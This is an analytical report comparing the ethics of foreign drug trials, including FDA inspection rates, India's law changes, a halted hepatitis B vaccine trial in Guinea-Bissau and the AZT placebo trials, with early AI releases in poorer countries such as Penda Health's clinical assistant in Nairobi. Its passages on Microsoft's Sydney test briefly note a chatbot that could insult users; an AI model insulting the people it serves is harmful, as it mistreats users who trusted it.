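Regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a common standard, Good Clinical Practice, in 1996 so that each region could use trials run in the others. Under this standard, sponsors send monitors to check investigators' data against the original records. A 2016 revision encouraged sponsors to focus these checks on the riskiest parts of a trial and clarified that they must supervise their contractors. The 2025 version goes further in the same direction and also covers remote visits and digital devices.

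Good Clinical Practice has no inspectors of its own and binds nobody until a country puts it into law. But the FDA's rule on foreign data gives companies that want to sell in the United States a strong reason to follow it. Before testing a new drug on Americans, a company must send the FDA its plans, and the agency has 30 days to object. A company that runs its trial entirely abroad can skip this step. It can still use the results later if it followed Good Clinical Practice, which includes review by an independent ethics committee, and if the FDA can inspect the site when it considers this necessary. Participants abroad therefore depend on local authorities for any check before the trial begins.

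The common standard, Good Clinical Practice, was also weaker in some respects than the one it replaced. Until 2008, the FDA expected foreign trials it had not reviewed in advance to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code, or local law if that protected people better. The declaration limits placebos when a proven treatment exists and discusses what participants should receive after a trial. Good Clinical Practice mostly covers procedure, so a sponsor can follow it and still give half the participants less than the best available treatment.

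### How often inspectors visit

The most detailed evidence on enforcement is *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the US health department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The audit covered drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. Of the 121 applications with enough information, 97, or 80 per cent, contained data from at least one foreign site. Ten contained no American data.

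The FDA had inspected 0.7 per cent of the foreign sites (45 of 6,485) and 1.9 per cent of the American ones (102 of 5,459).

By this count, the FDA inspected American sites about 2.7 times as often as foreign ones. The press repeated a much larger figure from the same audit, that the FDA was 16 times more likely to inspect an American site than a foreign one. That figure comes from a statistical model that grouped all of a trial's sites in one country and estimated the odds that the FDA had inspected any of them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

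Grouping the sites exaggerates the gap, because trials usually have many more sites in the United States than in any other country. Suppose a trial has 30 American sites and three Polish ones, and each site has a 2 per cent chance of being inspected. Inspectors then have a 45 per cent chance of visiting at least one American site and a 6 per cent chance of visiting at least one Polish site. The odds of a visit are about 13 times as high for the United States, even though every site was equally likely to be inspected. The figure of 2.7 is therefore a better guide to how much less often a doctor abroad could expect an inspector.

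Inspectors missed some rich countries as well as poor ones. Western Europe had 58 per cent of the foreign participants, but the FDA inspected no sites in Denmark or Norway for these applications. It also inspected none in Peru, where more than 13,000 people had taken part.

The low percentages make the FDA's oversight look somewhat weaker than it was. The agency inspected at least one site for almost every application for a new product, and it favoured sites with many participants, so a doctor who invented data at a large site had a greater than one in 144 chance of being inspected. But most inspections took place after the company had applied to sell the product. These inspections could keep false data out of the FDA's decision, but they came too late to protect the people in the trial. Inspectors on foreign trips generally had only one week, including travel, and could not easily stay longer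 if they found something wrong.

FDA inspections of drug research fell from 976 in fiscal 2017 to 537 in 2022, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. FDA officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of staff. The agency keeps no complete list of trial sites, so nobody can tell whether the share it inspects has fallen below the 2008 level. It now chooses its targets more systematically, using a tool that ranks investigators on 23 risk factors, including the number of serious adverse events. Staff usually pick three to five investigators per application.

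Between fiscal 2012 and March 2023, 28 per cent of the inspections were abroad. India had 730 of these, nearly four times as many as Canada, which had the next most. Many of the Indian inspections probably concerned small studies comparing a generic drug with the original, which are different from trials of new medicines, so the high number may not reflect close attention to a country with a troubled record.

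GAO also counted 922 inspections of ethics committees in the United States and none abroad. This gap is serious because a foreign trial's ethics committee may be the only independent body that reviews it in advance. In Kano, an inspector who asked for the committee's minutes would probably have found that the approval letter for Pfizer's Trovan trial was backdated.

The FDA gave its most serious classification to only 3 per cent of the inspections that took place between 2012 and 2020. That could mean that most research was sound, but some of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed were frustrated that problems they had found, such as failures to follow the protocol, had not led to a harsher classification. Neither audit measured whether participants came to less harm where inspections were more common, so neither can show that the common rules made trials safer.

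### India's changes of law

India comes closest to a natural experiment on host-country rules because it has both loosened and tightened them. Mendiratta and colleagues explain that until 2005, a multinational trial in India had to be one phase behind the rest of the world. If a drug had reached phase III elsewhere, Indians could join a phase II trial. People in other countries therefore faced the risks of each phase first. But Indians also got new drugs later, and their doctors joined the research after others had settled many of its questions.

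In 2005 India began letting foreign companies run later-phase trials there at the same time as in other countries, though drugs discovered abroad still needed phase I data from another country. The number of trials then grew quickly, and by 2010 the regulator was approving about 500 a year. Complaints followed that researchers had enrolled people without proper consent and had not compensated those who were harmed.

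The government tightened the rules in 2013, partly under pressure from the Supreme Court. Sponsors now had to pay for the treatment of injured participants and compensate the families of people who died because of a trial. Ethics committees had to register with the regulator, and researchers had to film participants giving consent. Sponsors objected especially to the grounds for compensation, which at first included a drug's failure to work and the use of a placebo. Trials test whether a drug works, so a sponsor could have owed compensation even if nobody had done anything wrong. In 2014 the government limited both grounds to cases where participants had not received the available standard care.

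Approvals fell to about 100 in 2013, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped around 40 of its studies in India. The new rules can't explain the whole drop, because approvals had already roughly halved between 2010 and 2012. Parliament and the press were attacking the regulator during those years, which gave its officials good reason to be cautious. In 2013 the Supreme Court also delayed 162 trials that the regulator had approved. The rules, the court's intervention and the regulator's caution all tended to reduce the number of trials, so their effects are hard to separate.

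The government relaxed some of the requirements over the next few years, for example by limiting filming to vulnerable participants in trials of new drugs. New rules in 2019 set deadlines for the regulator's decisions, with the shortest for drugs developed in India, but kept the requirements to compensate participants and register ethics committees. So India tried to win back sponsors mainly by making approval faster and costs more predictable.

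Stricter law did not permanently drive foreign trials out of India. Mendiratta and colleagues found 473 clearly multinational phase II and III trials registered between 2013 and 2020, or about 59 a year. The true number is probably higher, because they excluded hundreds of entries with ambiguous data. Their study has no comparable figure for the years before 2013, so it can't show how many trials India lost.

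It is harder to tell whether the remaining trials became fairer or safer. Mendiratta and colleagues considered it unfair for a foreign sponsor to recruit more than 60 per cent of a multinational trial's participants in India. Of 362 trials that the registry listed as unfinished, 18 had foreign sponsors who planned to recruit at least that share for conditions no more common in India than elsewhere. Eight of the 18 sponsors were from Brazil, Malaysia or Russia, so countries that aren't rich also shifted risk onto Indians. However, the 60 per cent limit is the researchers' own judgement, and the 18 trials are only 5 per cent of the 362. Official counts of trial deaths don't settle whether trials became safer either.

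### The hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau

Guinea-Bissau, one of the world's poorest countries, used its powers more bluntly. In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded $1.6 million for a hepatitis B vaccine trial there. The researchers were from the Bandim Health Project, a Danish group that has worked in the country since 1978.

The researchers planned to enrol 14,000 newborns and randomly choose half to get a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say*. The others would get their first dose at six weeks, as the country's routine programme provides. Both groups would get tuberculosis and polio vaccines at birth. The researchers already accepted that the birth dose prevents hepatitis B, but they wanted to know whether it had other effects,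 good or bad. The main outcome was illness or death from any cause within 42 days. They also planned to look for eczema by age two and developmental problems by age five.

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a dose of hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth, because mothers can pass on the virus during delivery. Nearly one in five people in Guinea-Bissau have hepatitis B. If mothers in the trial had the virus at that rate, about 1,300 of the 7,000 babies in the later group would have been born to infected mothers. Not all of those babies would have caught it, but about 90 per cent of infants exposed at birth develop a chronic infection, and 15 to 25 per cent of people with one die from it.

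Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) argued that no baby would lose anything, because Guinea-Bissau did not yet vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B and was not due to start until 2028. The trial would give 7,000 babies an extra dose at birth and the rest the usual care, so fewer babies would be at risk than without the trial. The response also said that most African countries had not introduced the birth dose for all babies either, and that it was sensible to study its overall effects first.

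This is correct if the alternative is no trial. But critics compared the trial with vaccinating all 14,000 babies, which the researchers would presumably have had the staff to do. Compared with that, the trial leaves 7,000 babies without a proven vaccine for six weeks. The disagreement is about what a sponsor owes the people it enrolls. If it owes them only the care they would have received anyway, it has to provide less in countries with worse health services.

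Several doctors compared the trial to the Tuskegee study, according to Michigan Public's *A vaccine trial is called 'unethical' and a 'unique' opportunity* (2026), republished from the US broadcaster NPR. The comparison is too harsh, since the Tuskegee researchers deceived men they knew were ill and kept them from treatment, whereas Bandim planned to ask for parents' consent and to withhold nothing that the health service already provided. Christine Grady, a former head of bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health's hospital, made the more basic objection that a study has to answer a valuable question, and that this vaccine has long been known to be safe and effective. The WHO also objected that the researchers were looking for harms "without sufficient credible evidence of a safety signal", as CIDRAP News' *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical* reported.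 Bandim's supporters could point to earlier studies in The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau that had raised a possible link between the vaccine and deaths. But outside statisticians had recently concluded that Bandim systematically overstated the results of its trials, which Bandim disputes.

Americans might also have used the trial's results. Less than two weeks before the trial became public, the CDC's vaccine advisers had voted to stop recommending a birth dose for every American baby. *‘Suspended or Cancelled’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Christine Stabell Benn, one of Bandim's leaders, was an adviser to that committee.

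It is unclear whether the country's ethics committee properly reviewed the original plan. The protocol gives an approval number and a date, November 5, 2025. A military coup took place later that month, and the new health minister, Quinhin Nantote, suspended the trial on January 22. He told reporters that the six-person committee had not met to review it, according to AP. But at the same briefing he said the committee had lacked the technical resources to approve it, which suggests that it considered the trial in some form. The University of Southern Denmark, to which Bandim belongs, later put the trial on hold and asked the WHO to review it. Its dean of health sciences was concerned about possible conflicts of interest in the local approval, according to CIDRAP News' *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau*.

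Neither international body involved could stop the trial. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, has a checklist for sponsors that includes approval from the national drug regulator, the national ethics committee and the government. It offered experts to help Guinea-Bissau assess the trial, but its director, Jean Kaseya, said the decision belonged to the country. The WHO started asking questions after others raised concerns, and it found no public protocol. In February it warned of "serious and potentially irreversible harm" to newborns. The US health department at first insisted the trial was going ahead, but Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister, João Bernardo Vieira, eventually told Reuters, "It's not going to happen, period", according to CIDRAP News' *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*.

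The researchers tried again with a new design. Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) added a placebo and hepatitis B and HIV tests for mothers. The researchers had earlier resisted testing, partly because they could not guarantee treatment for mothers who tested positive. The national ethics committee approved the new version in July. The Danish university's ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in September, and the dean approved the trial on October 7.

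But the government had not lifted its suspension. In October, police raided Bandim's premises and seized a batch of the vaccine. Nantote said he was surprised to learn from the media that the trial might go ahead, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau*, a republished BBC report. By early November the trial was over. One of the researchers said the trial had failed to get government approval and called this a "significant setback" for African science, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026). The police inquiry was still open.

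A poor country can therefore overrule a rich sponsor, even after two ethics committees have supported the trial. The government may have been wrong to block the trial the second time, since the new version answered some of the main objections to the first. It also had unusual help from journalists and experts around the world, who were examining the trial because it was tied up with a political fight over vaccines in the United States. A less famous trial with a weak ethics approval might well have started on time.

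The dispute may also mean that babies in Guinea-Bissau get the birth dose sooner. The WHO is working with the government to bring its introduction forward, possibly to early 2027.

### What AI rules offer a host country

Guinea-Bissau could stop the trial partly because it took place on its territory. The researchers needed local mothers, staff and premises, and the police could seize the vaccine. A company that tries out a chatbot there may have no staff or servers in the country. The government could order phone companies to block the chatbot but couldn't easily inspect it. So an international agreement giving host countries access to information would be more valuable for AI than for drugs.

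The strongest AI rules apply to foreign companies but mainly protect people in the places that adopted them. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, and generally requires those outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including through access to its source code. Kenya could pass a similar law, but a company would lose far less by leaving the Kenyan market than by leaving the European one.

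Kenyans may benefit from the European rules anyway. Most of the large American developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A developer that tests a model to satisfy the code will often release the same model elsewhere, so Kenyans get some of the protection without a law of their own. They get less protection from faults that differ between countries, such as bad advice in Swahili about local crisis services. The Kenyan government also has no right to see the test results or the incident reports that companies send to Brussels or California.

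The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest counterpart to the body that wrote Good Clinical Practice. It began in 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, and develops shared methods so that countries can interpret each other's tests. A joint exercise in ten languages gave Kenya evidence about how models perform in Swahili, which it would have struggled to produce alone. But the network can't force a company to hand over a model. The exercise used open-weight models, and the institutes depend on developers' cooperation to test the most advanced closed models.

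The United Nations includes far more countries but has even less power over companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel can publish assessments, and any government can raise concerns in the dialogue. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has the power to examine a model or order a company to withdraw one.

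The table compares what a country such as Kenya would get from these arrangements with what it can demand in a drug trial on its territory.

| Arrangement | Inspection | Data | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial under the host's law | Yes | Yes, from the sponsor | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No, only for EU authorities | Only what becomes public | No |
| EU code of practice | No | Only what becomes public | No |
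| Network of AI safety institutes | Only of models that developers share or publish | Shared methods and some test results | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | Published assessments | No |

None of these arrangements gives Kenya a veto, so it would have to rely on its own law, as Guinea-Bissau did. Kenya's suspension of Worldcoin shows that this can work, but Worldcoin had people and scanning devices in the country, and a chatbot company may have no people or equipment there.

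### A race to the lightest rules?

Countries that want investment have a reason to keep their rules light, and India's experience partly supports this worry. Trials multiplied when it dropped the phase rule, and the government softened its 2013 requirements after sponsors complained. But India kept the compensation requirement, which costs sponsors money, and foreign trials continued. Similarly, GovAI's study of AI releases linked delays in Europe partly to legal uncertainty, and those delays had disappeared by early 2026 although the law was no weaker. Sponsors and AI companies seem to tolerate strict rules better than unpredictable ones, at least in large markets.

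Small countries have less room to be strict, because a company can leave them out. They could gain some bargaining power by adopting the same requirements as their neighbours, so that one set of tests would satisfy them all. But common rules can end up weak, as the FDA's move away from the Declaration of Helsinki shows. If governments agreed to accept developers' own safety tests without checking them, companies would save work, but users might be no safer.

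AI rules also lack an equivalent of the FDA's condition on foreign data. However weakly the FDA enforces it, that condition makes a company's access to American patients depend partly on how it treated people in places like Kano. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model can use what it learned from a pilot in Lagos to argue in Brussels that the model is safe, without showing that it told the Nigerian users about the test or counted their complaints. The EU could ask for that evidence without Nigeria passing a law or Europe sending inspectors. But it would have less leverage than the FDA, because a developer doesn't need EU approval before a launch and can avoid the question by not mentioning the pilot.

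## Is early access exploitation or a benefit?

A government that could refuse a foreign trial or an untested chatbot may still want it, because its people could gain from going first. But its people may gain and still get an unfair deal. Doctors and philosophers argued about this in the late 1990s, after researchers gave placebos to pregnant women with HIV in Africa and Asia, even though a drug that would have protected many of their babies was already in routine use in the United States.

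### The AZT trials

In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine (AZT) cut the transmission of HIV from mother to baby by two-thirds. Women took it five times a day, starting between the 14th and 34th week of pregnancy, and received it through a drip during labour. Their babies then took it for six weeks. This regimen became standard care in the United States the same year, but it cost about $800 per patient, and most developing countries could neither afford nor administer it.

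Researchers therefore tested shorter courses. The CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* describes a trial that the Thai health ministry and Mahidol University ran with the CDC. From May 1996, they randomly assigned 397 women in Bangkok to a placebo or to AZT tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy, a course costing about $50. The babies got no AZT, and their mothers fed them formula. The estimated risk of transmission was 9.2 per cent with AZT and 18.6 per cent with the placebo.

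Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American campaign group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 1997, arguing that researchers should compare the short course with a treatment known to work. In a letter to the US health secretary, Public Citizen complained that only one of 16 trials in developing countries gave AZT to every group, while both of the US government's trials at home gave all women effective drugs.

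The journal's executive editor supported them in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (Angell, 1997). She argued that researchers may use a placebo only when no effective treatment exists. She thought consent was not enough, because researchers have much more knowledge and authority than participants. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, whose defenders had also said the men would probably have gone untreated anyway.

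Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the CDC, rejected the comparison in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that nobody had shown the American regimen to work in poor countries, which could not pay for it anyway, and that a placebo group would give a definite answer about the cheaper regimen. *Ethical Issues in International Research*, a chapter of a 2001 report by a US government bioethics commission, lists three further defences: the women were no worse off than they would have been outside the trial, a placebo trial needed fewer participants and less time, and governments could provide the cheaper regimen if it worked.

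Some African researchers also resented the criticism. Edward Mbidde of Uganda called the objections "ethical imperialism", and the American AIDS researcher David Ho wrote in Time that the trials were created "for Africans, by Africans".

The argument about speed has some force. The Thai researchers planned to enrol 392 women to detect a fall in transmission from 24 to 12 per cent. If they had compared the short course with a treatment that cut the rate to 8 per cent, a standard calculation suggests they would have needed about 1,750. The placebo group was also useful because its transmission rate was lower than the 24.2 per cent recorded among untreated women at the same hospitals a few years earlier. If the short course had done nothing, comparing its results with that older rate would have made it look effective.

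A later Thai trial used no placebo. Marc Lallemant and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,437 women to four combinations of longer and shorter AZT courses for mother and baby. Angell wrote that the NIH had pressed Lallemant to include a placebo group. The researchers stopped the shortest combination early because its transmission rate was 10.5 per cent, while the other three ranged from 4.7 to 8.6 per cent. Public Citizen's *Statement Concerning an Ethical NEJM Study* (2000) cited the trial as proof that the placebos in other trials had been unnecessary. The trial probably shows that a study without placebos could have worked in Thailand. But Public Citizen relied partly on the placebo groups it had condemned to judge that the shortest course was better than nothing.

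In the first Thai trial, 35 babies in the placebo group and 17 in the AZT group were infected with HIV, so about 18 more babies would probably have escaped infection if all the women had taken the short course of AZT. About 20,000 women with HIV gave birth in Thailand each year. At the trial's rates, treating all of them would have prevented about 1,900 infections a year, or 36 a week. A placebo trial that brought treatment forward by one week could therefore have spared more babies than it harmed. But Thailand did not start its national programme until 2000, two years after the results, so the trial's speed mattered less than its defenders suggested. Angell would reject the calculation anyway, because she thought researchers must not trade a participant's welfare for the benefit of future patients.

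### Two meanings of "standard of care"

Both sides agreed that the control group should receive the standard of care, but they disagreed about whether that meant the best proven treatment anywhere (the global reading) or whatever people in the host country would otherwise get (the local reading). For most of these women, the local standard was no treatment.

In 2000, the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki to require that trials in any country compare new treatments with the best current method. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* describes how bodies such as Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics then issued guidelines that allowed exceptions. The declaration now also allows exceptions if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection is serious and irreversible,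 so the AZT trials would still break the rule.

Under the local reading, researchers can justify leaving people without care for a long time. In 1997, researchers in Mumbai began a largely NIH-funded trial of a cheap test for cervical cancer, in which one group of women got no screening. They followed the women until the end of 2015. Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016), in *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants*, objected that many studies had already confirmed that the test worked. The trial's defenders replied that earlier studies had measured how well the test found disease, not whether it prevented deaths. The trial found that screening cut deaths from cervical cancer by about 31 per cent.

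"Local" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Alex John London distinguishes between the care people actually receive and the care that local experts consider right for their conditions. In the AZT dispute, the two differed largely because of money. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?*, an essay in an Indian medical ethics journal, complained that the debate focused on methods and ignored that treatment existed but was unaffordable. In March 1998, soon after the Thai results, AZT's maker, Glaxo Wellcome, cut its price for pregnant women in developing countries by up to 75 per cent. The local standard therefore depended partly on a price that one company could change.

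For a chatbot, the test on the local reading is whether people in Nairobi are better off with an unfinished system than with none. On the global reading, it is whether they get the best safeguards the company already has. The defence based on cost is much weaker here than it was for AZT. Treating each woman with AZT cost another $800, but a company that has built a filter for its American users can usually switch it on in Kenya for very little, so local conditions hardly justify leaving it out. Safeguards that need local work, such as checking Swahili answers or finding crisis services, would cost more.

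### Four accounts of a fair deal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The victim needn't end up worse off. In an example from John Locke, a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually costs £100. The captain would rather pay than sink, but the price is still unjust.

In *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer judges whether a deal is exploitative by comparing its terms with those that informed people would reach in a competitive market, where neither side could profit from the other's desperation. He treats whether a deal is wrong as a separate question from whether anyone should forbid it. A student in Lagos may learn a lot from an unfinished AI tutor, and a rule that kept it out of Nigeria would not obviously help her. But if the company pays people in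 California to look for the same faults, it may be taking advantage of her by offering nothing but access.

Wertheimer's test is less helpful where poverty is the problem. People with few alternatives may accept very low pay for a risky job in a competitive market, so the market price can be fair by his standard even when the background conditions are unjust. Philosophers call this structural exploitation, because the unfairness lies in the rules and institutions around the deal.

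Under the duty of reasonable availability, set out in international guidelines from 1993, the sponsor of a successful product should make it reasonably available to the community that helped test it. Johnson & Johnson's covid-19 vaccine illustrates the problem this rule addresses. South Africans took part in its trials, but in 2021 the company sent millions of doses bottled in South Africa to Europe while most South Africans were still unvaccinated. For AI, the rule would mean that the first users get the repaired product at a price they can afford. They would get nothing if the product failed, even though they took the same risk.

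Partly for that reason, researchers and ethicists who met in Malawi in 2001 proposed the "fair benefits" framework. Under it, a host community could accept other benefits, such as health care during the trial, jobs, training or a share of the profits, and decide for itself whether the package was fair. They also proposed a public record of these agreements, so that a poor community could see what others had obtained. An AI company could offer free access for schools or pay for better data in local languages. But a community would have to negotiate for these benefits, and a company that offers a chatbot to millions of individuals doesn't need an agreement with any community.

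London thinks bargaining is the wrong model, because the neediest communities have the least power to hold out for more. In his view, justice requires research to address the host population's urgent health needs and to help its institutions meet them, so a sponsor can't make up for an irrelevant study by building a clinic. By this standard, testing a companion chatbot on Indian teenagers to perfect it for Americans would be wrong even if the company paid them well. A tool that helps overstretched nurses in rural India would be a better candidate for testing there. The rule could block a harmless test that participants would welcome. It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which someone can use for homework, medical questions or fraud.

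Varmus and Satcher accepted part of this position, writing that using poor populations to test drugs "for use solely in developed countries" violates basic ethics. The AZT dispute was about what else a sponsor owes when the research does concern a local need.

The table applies the four accounts to Microsoft's test of Sydney and to OpenAI's offer of a free year of ChatGPT Go in India.

| Account | What it asks | Sydney | ChatGPT Go |
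|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | Would informed people who could easily refuse have accepted the terms? | Unclear. They didn't know the chatbot might insult them | Probably |
| Reasonable availability | Can the first users get the finished product at an affordable price? | Yes. The new Bing was free | Yes for a year. After that it depends on the price |
| Fair benefits | Did the host community agree to a package it considered fair? | No known agreement | No known agreement |
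| London | Does the test serve an urgent local need? | Not obviously | Only indirectly, through cheaper access |

None of the accounts gives a strong reason to object to the ChatGPT Go offer, which created little new risk. The Sydney test looks worse, mainly because of what Microsoft didn't tell people.

### The case for going first

The most direct benefit is access. For someone who lives hours from a doctor or can't pay for a tutor, the alternative to an imperfect AI system may be no help at all. Some evidence suggests that such systems are useful in poorer countries. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to build an assistant that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Patients were not significantly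 more likely to say they felt better, and staff from Penda and OpenAI worked on the study. GPT-4o was already available worldwide, but this use was new, and Kenyan patients were among the first to benefit.

Waiting also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a faulty product. If Penda had waited a year for a better model, its clinicians would have kept making mistakes that the existing model could catch. Critics of European regulation count late releases as a loss to Europeans, so it would be odd to assume that early releases only harm Indians.

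Early users can also gain skills and influence. Local programmers learn what a model can do and build businesses on it. Companies can fix a model's faults in Hindi or Yoruba more easily before they have settled its design. A 2025 essay for Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that Africa's many languages and cultures make it well suited to testing how models cope with unfamiliar conditions. It suggests that African researchers could offer their expertise in exchange for access to models.

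Officials in India and Africa have often worried more about missing out than about going first. India's November 2025 guidelines on AI list "innovation over restraint" as a principle. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, warned against Africa being left behind and having to catch up again. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that wider adoption, and managing its consequences, was a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown at the frontier. These statements support access in general, but they don't show that people want to try systems before anyone else has checked them.

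### The case against

The main objection is about who bears the risk. Suppose a product has a fault that harms one user in 10,000, and the company discovers it during a pilot with a million users in one country. About 100 people are harmed. The company then fixes the fault and releases the product to 200 million people elsewhere, which spares about 20,000 of them from harm. But the 100 people harmed in the pilot may get nothing in return.

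Early users may also find it harder to get compensation than later customers. A Kenyan who sues an American company has to find a lawyer, establish which country's courts will hear the case and obtain records held abroad. The families in Pfizer's Trovan trial waited 15 years for their first payments, even though the trial took place at a known hospital and had a list of participants.

In this example the company could easily afford to compensate the 100 people harmed, so cost is a poor excuse for not doing it. Giving each of them $50,000 would cost $5 million, or 2.5 cents for each of the 200 million later users. The hard part would be finding the victims and showing that the product had harmed them.

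Early access may not bring the promised influence either. A complaint from India did not lead Microsoft to fix Sydney before its American launch. The Brookings essay says developers "unilaterally control" which parts of their models they share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, said in an interview for the essay that companies were sceptical when he asked for access. The essay therefore calls for international agreements on sharing AI's benefits and suggests that African governments negotiate for access together with other countries.

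Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, describes a similar imbalance in the work behind AI. People in poorer countries label data and rate answers for low pay, but face the same subscription prices as everyone else for advanced tools. He notes that cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek are an alternative, but worries about censorship and weak safeguards. Such competition can lower prices without making it easier for an injured user to get help.

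Some people in India also want more control over the terms. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". People can want both early access and a stronger institute than India has now, since a country that can test a model itself is better placed to accept it.

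The reason for choosing a place can also be insulting. In 2020, two French doctors suggested running coronavirus vaccine trials in Africa, where one of them said there were "no masks, no treatments, no resuscitation". openDemocracy's *Coronavirus must not repeat the injustice of AIDS treatment, particularly for Africans* reports that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Ethiopian head of the World Health Organization, blamed a "colonial mentality". Africans needed covid vaccines, and some later joined trials of them, but people were angered by the idea that a lack of care made Africans convenient subjects.

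### Facts that would settle a case

A local request for a release is good evidence that the product meets a local need, especially if the request came before the company chose the country. In Bangkok, the Thai health ministry and a Thai university helped start the AZT trial, and in Nairobi, Penda built its own assistant. Nobody in India is known to have asked Microsoft for Sydney. A request is weaker evidence if the company paid for it, or if officials spoke for people they hadn't consulted. It can also be unclear who speaks for a country. Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee and health minister disagreed about the hepatitis B vaccine trial.

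It takes longer to find out whether the product stays available and affordable. Thailand provided short-course AZT nationally, and in 2016 the World Health Organization recognized it for eliminating mother-to-child transmission of HIV as a public health problem. In much of Africa, most pregnant women with HIV were still getting no such treatment in 2005. The same research therefore led to a fair outcome much sooner in Thailand than in much of Africa. For AI, one would need to know the price after the free period, whether the first users got the repaired version as soon as everyone else, and whether it worked equally well in their language.

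It also matters who pays when something goes wrong. A free chatbot is a bad deal for someone who follows its advice and ends up with a hospital bill she can't pay. An early release is much easier to defend if the company has agreed in advance to cover such costs and she can claim without going to court in California. Otherwise, she and her family are in effect helping to pay for a safety test that mostly benefits other people.

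## What safeguards would a staged AI release need?

A staged release needs people outside the company who can approve or stop it and count the harm it causes. It also needs enough users at each stage for a lack of reported harm to be evidence of safety. Two medical AI projects, one in Kenya and one in Utah, had some of these protections, but neither was large enough to detect rare harms.

### Penda Health in Nairobi

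AI Consult, the assistant that Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but makes the final decision.

Penda introduced the tool in steps. It first audited 100 random cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice. Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, it gave a new version to a random half of the clinicians across 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits, though its two comparison groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Their ratings imply that the tool cut diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29 per cent of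 visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent. These levels are rough because the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error.

A Kenyan ethics committee, the health ministry and Nairobi County approved the study. The committee didn't require specific consent, because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and the researchers used only routine data. Patients had signed Penda's general form, which covered research on their records and follow-up calls. Patients who hadn't signed were left out of the study but could still see a clinician who used the tool.

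Penda tracked harm through safety reports from its staff, which its own quality team reviewed. There were 12 reports, five from the group without the tool and seven from the group with it, including one death in each group. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study, so neither organisation behind it was neutral.

Penda also ran the tool silently for the comparison group, recording alerts that the clinicians couldn't see. The patient who died in that group was a young adult with chest pain, and the tool had produced several red alerts. In a similar study, an ethics committee should decide beforehand whether someone must read the hidden alerts and step in, which might save a life but would weaken the comparison.

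*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later trial with stronger protections. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Its sponsor was PATH, the organisation behind the HPV vaccine projects in India. Patients gave written consent after learning that clinicians might use AI. An independent monitoring board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The investigators had to report serious adverse events to the board and the ethics committees within 48 hours.

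Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, results were slightly better with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so ethics committees and local authorities were left to oversee the trial.

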